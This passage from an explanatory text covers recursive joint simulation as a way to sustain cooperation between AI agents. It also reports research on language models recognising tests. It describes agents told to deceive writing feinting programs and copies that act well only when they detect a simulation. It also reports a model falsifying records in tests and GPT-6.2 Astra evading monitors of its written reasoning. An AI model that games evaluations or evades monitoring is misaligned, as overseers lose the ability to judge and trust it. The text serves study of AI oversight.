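Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Before writing a new program, each agent could read the one its opponent had used last time. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. Each pairing played ten times in a row, and the researchers repeated this ten times. Only the agents told to deceive wrote programs with feints. They also tried to exploit their opponents most often, but did not substantially outscore them. Agents told not to deceive mostly added countermeasures when they revised their programs. They also accounted for most of the direct imitation of opponents' programs.

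## Joint simulation with copies that cannot tell whether they are real

The programs in the last section ran each other separately. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) studies a device that simulates both agents together. Before two AI agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, the device has copies of them play it and shows both agents the result. The agents then choose their own moves, and only these moves determine the payoffs.

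One device runs all the copies, so neither agent needs the other's weights or the compute to run them. A side with little compute is at no disadvantage, as long as someone pays for the device and both sides trust it.

### Why a single simulation changes nothing

Suppose the copies have no screen of their own. Each agent could follow the rule "cooperate if the other's copy cooperated". If both copies cooperated and both agents followed the rule, each agent would earn 3.

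But an agent that sees a simulation knows that it is real, because the copies see none. Its move can no longer influence what the other agent does, so it earns 4 instead of 3 by defecting. The other agent reasons the same way, so both defect whatever their copies did, and each gets 1. Mutual defection is therefore still the only equilibrium outcome, as it would be if they played twice and only the second round counted.

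Adding more simulations doesn't prevent defection if the agents know how many there will be. If there are always three nested simulations, an agent that has watched three encounters knows it is real and defects.

### A run with two nested encounters

The proposed solution is to give the copies a screen too, so that they watch copies of their own, and so on. To keep this from going on forever, the device has a fixed chance of not starting each simulation, for example 1 percent. If it doesn't start one, the agents at that level have to choose without seeing anything.

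Suppose the device starts two simulations, one inside the other, and then refuses to start a third. The agents choose in this order:

| Who chooses | What they see | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Copies in the inner simulation | Nothing | Both cooperate |
| Copies in the outer simulation | One encounter, in which both cooperated | Both cooperate |
| Real agents | Two encounters, in which everyone cooperated | Both cooperate and earn 3 |

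These agents follow a strategy called grim trigger. They cooperate until a defection appears on the screen and defect from then on. If one of the innermost copies had defected, everyone above it would have defected too, and the real agents would have earned 1 each.

With a refusal chance of *r*, a run contains 1/*r* encounters on average, one of which is real. At 1 percent, the average is 100. An agent cannot tell whether it is real by counting the encounters it has watched. An agent that has watched two is real if the device stopped there and a copy if the device started more. Of all runs with at least two simulations, 1 percent have exactly two, so the agent's chance of being real is 1 percent. The chance is the same for an agent that has watched none or fifty.

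Philosophers disagree about how to assign such probabilities when someone may face the same moment more than once. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters wake a sleeper once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory in between. Some philosophers think that on waking she should give heads a probability of one half, and others say one third. The device mostly avoids this dispute because an agent knows how many encounters it has watched before it chooses, and each number occurs at most once in a run. Two of the three standard methods therefore give the same 1 percent. If the agents had to consent to each simulation before it started, the dispute would matter again, because those moments would all look alike to them.

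### When cooperation holds

The simulated encounters act as the earlier rounds of a repeated game, as with the ε program, and the real encounter is the last round. Only the last round counts, but the players don't know which round that is.

The probability that a run has exactly *t* simulations is *r*(1 − *r*)*ᵗ*. In an infinitely repeated game where each round counts 1 − *r* times as much as the one before, the round that follows *t* others makes up the same share of the total. Any pair of strategies therefore earns the same on average in both games, and Kovařík and colleagues conclude that both have the same equilibria. Joint simulation is riskier, because the payoffs depend on a single encounter. If two players take turns exploiting each other, each receives a payoff of about 2 in the repeated game, but under joint simulation one receives 4 and the other nothing.

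To find out when grim trigger is an equilibrium, consider an agent that has seen only cooperation:

- If it cooperates, the real agents cooperate and it earns 3.
- If it defects and is real, it earns 4. This has probability *r*.
- If it defects and is a copy, every agent above it defects, and its real counterpart earns 1.

Defecting is therefore worth 4*r* + (1 − *r*) = 1 + 3*r*, which is at most 3 when *r* is at most 2/3. The ε program has the same limit. At a refusal chance of 2/3, the device runs half a simulation on average.

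Joint simulation can also keep the three pirates honest, which separate simulations with private random numbers could not. Both of the other pirates now see the same defection on the screen, so both hire a lawyer. A pirate that defects gets 14 if it is real and 9 if it is a copy. If it is real with probability *r*, it gets 9 + 5*r* on average. Honest cooperation gives it 10, so it has no reason to defect if *r* is at most 20 percent.

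A strict limit on the number of simulations makes cooperation break down. Suppose the device starts each simulation with a probability of 80 percent but never runs more than three. An agent that has watched three encounters knows that it is real and defects. An agent that has watched two is either real or a copy whose observers will defect anyway, so it defects too. The same reasoning applies to agents that have watched one or none.

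Some games allow cooperation even when the number of simulations is strictly limited. Suppose the players can also choose a joint project, which gives each of them 2.5 if both choose it and gives both nothing if only one does. The device runs one simulation with probability one half, and otherwise runs none. Agents that see a cooperative simulation know they are real and choose the project, and agents that see a defection defect. An agent that sees no simulation is equally likely to be real or a copy. If it cooperates, it averages (3 + 2.5)/2 = 2.75, and if it defects, it averages (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5. Real agents can reward the copies' cooperation because both choosing the project is itself an equilibrium.

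### The same device supports extortion

If the chance of refusal is low enough, the device can sustain the same wide range of results as programs that share a public list of random numbers. Many of these results are unfair, and mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

In one example from Kovařík and colleagues, one agent has to cooperate while the other defects whenever the number of encounters on the screen is divisible by ten. If either agent departs from this pattern, both defect from then on. With a 1 percent chance of refusal, the exploited agent averages 2.7 and the other averages 3.1.

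The pattern can be much harsher. An agent that has to accept exploitation in three of every five encounters averages about 1.2, while the other averages about 3.6. The exploited agent still accepts this because refusing would bring it only about 1.

The researchers expect joint simulation to improve outcomes in practice because its use is voluntary. Each owner must hand the decision to an agent that the device can run, and presumably does so only if it expects to gain. This protects owners from doing worse than they would without the device, but the gain can be small, since an owner who expects 1.2 instead of 1 still has reason to agree. An owner who publishes an extortionate program first can make the other choose between 1.2 and 1, as the seller did by fixing its agent's price at 99.

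### Whether a copy can tell

Everything so far assumes that a copy cannot tell it is a copy. But a capable agent might notice that it is in a simulation and behave well there, misleading the predictor about what it would do in reality.

Kovařík and colleagues argue that a simulation can in principle be indistinguishable from reality to an AI agent, because the agent receives its surroundings as a stream of bits and a simulation can supply the same bits. One objection is that a simulation cannot be conscious and that an agent can tell whether it is conscious. Kovařík and colleagues reply that an AI agent is a program on a computer in either case. Many simple programs already go through tests that they cannot distinguish from real use.

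In one example, Alice and Bob would each give up to $100,000 to a charity if the other did too, but each worries that the other will hold back. Both send a program to Cecile, whom they trust. Each program reads a list of earlier donations and returns an amount to donate. Cecile runs nested simulations of the programs and pays the amounts that the outermost ones return. The programs receive only the list, so none can tell whether its output moves real money.

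Simulation would be much harder if each agent had to make the payment from its owner's online bank account. Cecile would have to build a replica of the bank that the agent could not tell from the real one, including all the information it could look up there. The researchers expect the difficulty to rise sharply with an agent's contact with the world, and leave open how widely the method can be applied. They suggest that cryptography might replace Cecile, and that designers should look for ways to prove that an agent could not tell the simulation from reality.

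A copy must also care about the real outcome, because one that cared about its own simulated payoff would defect. The philosopher Adam Elga described a case in 2004 in which captors make copies of a villain, Dr. Evil, and threaten to torture the copies unless they surrender. Dr. Evil may then surrender in case he is one of them. This threat would not work on the agents the device needs, because they care only about the real world.

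### How much recognition the device can survive

A simple extension of the model shows that occasional recognition need not end cooperation. Suppose a copy notices that it is a copy with probability *a*, independently each time, and a real agent never mistakes itself for one. A copy that notices still cooperates, since defecting would only spoil the real outcome. An agent that notices nothing is now real with probability

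*r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*))

It cooperates as long as this is at most 2/3.

| Refusal chance | Average number of encounters | Highest recognition rate at which cooperation holds |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 50% |
| 10% | 10 | 94% |
| 1% | 100 | 99.5% |

Running more simulations therefore compensates for copies that often recognize they are in one, but it costs more. At the earlier price of 0.42 cents per reply, an average run costs 84 cents when the refusal chance is 1 percent and less than 2 cents when it is 50 percent.

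Running more simulations does not help if the real agents can tell that they are real. Suppose each real agent has a probability *b* of finding proof that it is real, perhaps in a bank's live records, and defects when it does. Each then averages a payoff of 3 − 2*b*, or 2.6 if *b* is 20 percent.

An agent that always suspects it is being tested can still be predicted by running copies of it. If the real agent and its copies receive exactly the same input, they are equally suspicious and cooperate equally often.

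### How often language models recognise tests

Developers usually measure how often a model recognizes tests by searching its written reasoning for statements that it may be in one. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized when researchers were testing it.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI tracked this kind of reasoning through a stage of its o3 model's training that rewarded solving hard tasks and came before any safety training. During this stage, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it was facing an alignment test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although the training included no such tests. In capability tests, the share stayed at zero.

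Stated awareness of alignment tests varies widely among newer models. Forkast reports that the safety lab Apollo Research found it in 43 percent of samples from a version of GPT-5.5, 16 percent from GPT-5.6 Sol, and 41.1 percent from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes this finding and adds that GPT-6 Astra already recognised tests often, sometimes without writing it down. He expects later Astra models to always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course.

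A drop in stated awareness is therefore hard to interpret. One of the o3 tests tempted the model to falsify records. Between the end of that training stage and release, reasoning about oversight or grading fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent of samples, and misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing such thoughts down.

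A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave better in it. In many of the o3 tests, misconduct stayed high or rose as the model reasoned more about how someone might be grading or watching it. Recognition has changed the results of some alignment tests, but these percentages don't measure how often a model hides what it would otherwise do.

Such reasoning is rare in real use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.03 percent of sampled ChatGPT replies and 0.01 percent of internal conversations with its coding agent. None of the confirmed cases showed that the model knew it was in real use. This is mildly encouraging for joint simulation, where recognising reality does more harm than recognising a test. But most of those conversations were presumably ordinary requests, which give a model little reason to wonder whether they are real. An agent about to close a large deal might look harder for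 signs of whether the deal is real.

### What recognition does to one-sided simulation

A simulator that runs a copy unilaterally loses more if the copy recognizes that it is being simulated. As Transformer, a publication about AI, wrote of GPT-6 Astra, when a model knows it is being evaluated, it is hard to tell whether the model is safe or "just knew it was being graded."

In Alice's trust game, suppose an AI that intends to steal recognises her simulation with probability *a* and cooperates in the simulations it recognises. If Alice simulates every time, stealing earns the AI 150*a* on average, compared with 25 for honest cooperation. Simulation therefore deters theft only if *a* is at most one in six. If *a* is 10 percent, Alice has to simulate in 93 percent of deals instead of 83 percent, and her average gain falls from 16.25 to 15.3.

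Simulation would barely work if an AI concealed its plans as often as GPT-5.6 Sol stated that it was in a test, and it would fail at GPT-6 Astra's rate. In that case, Alice could run the copy three times and walk out if it defected in any run. If the AI recognised each run independently with a probability of 41.1 percent, it would recognise all three only 7 percent of the time and would do better to be honest. But if something about Alice's test environment reveals that it is a test, the AI will probably notice in every run, and further runs will not help.

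Reading the copy's reasoning may not solve the problem either. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its written reasoning, according to the system card highlights that Mowshowitz quotes.

A copy can also mislead a simulator even if it cannot tell that it is simulated. Suppose a seller's agent knows that a buyer runs it 7,700 times before making one real offer. Any given run then has a 1 in 7,701 chance of being the real one. Refusing a price of 60 almost certainly loses no sale, and may persuade the buyer to offer more. An agent that reasons this way will hold out for a high price every time, including in the real negotiation. As with the seller that refused anything below 99, the buyer's acceptance curve is then accurate but does not reveal the lowest price the owner would accept.
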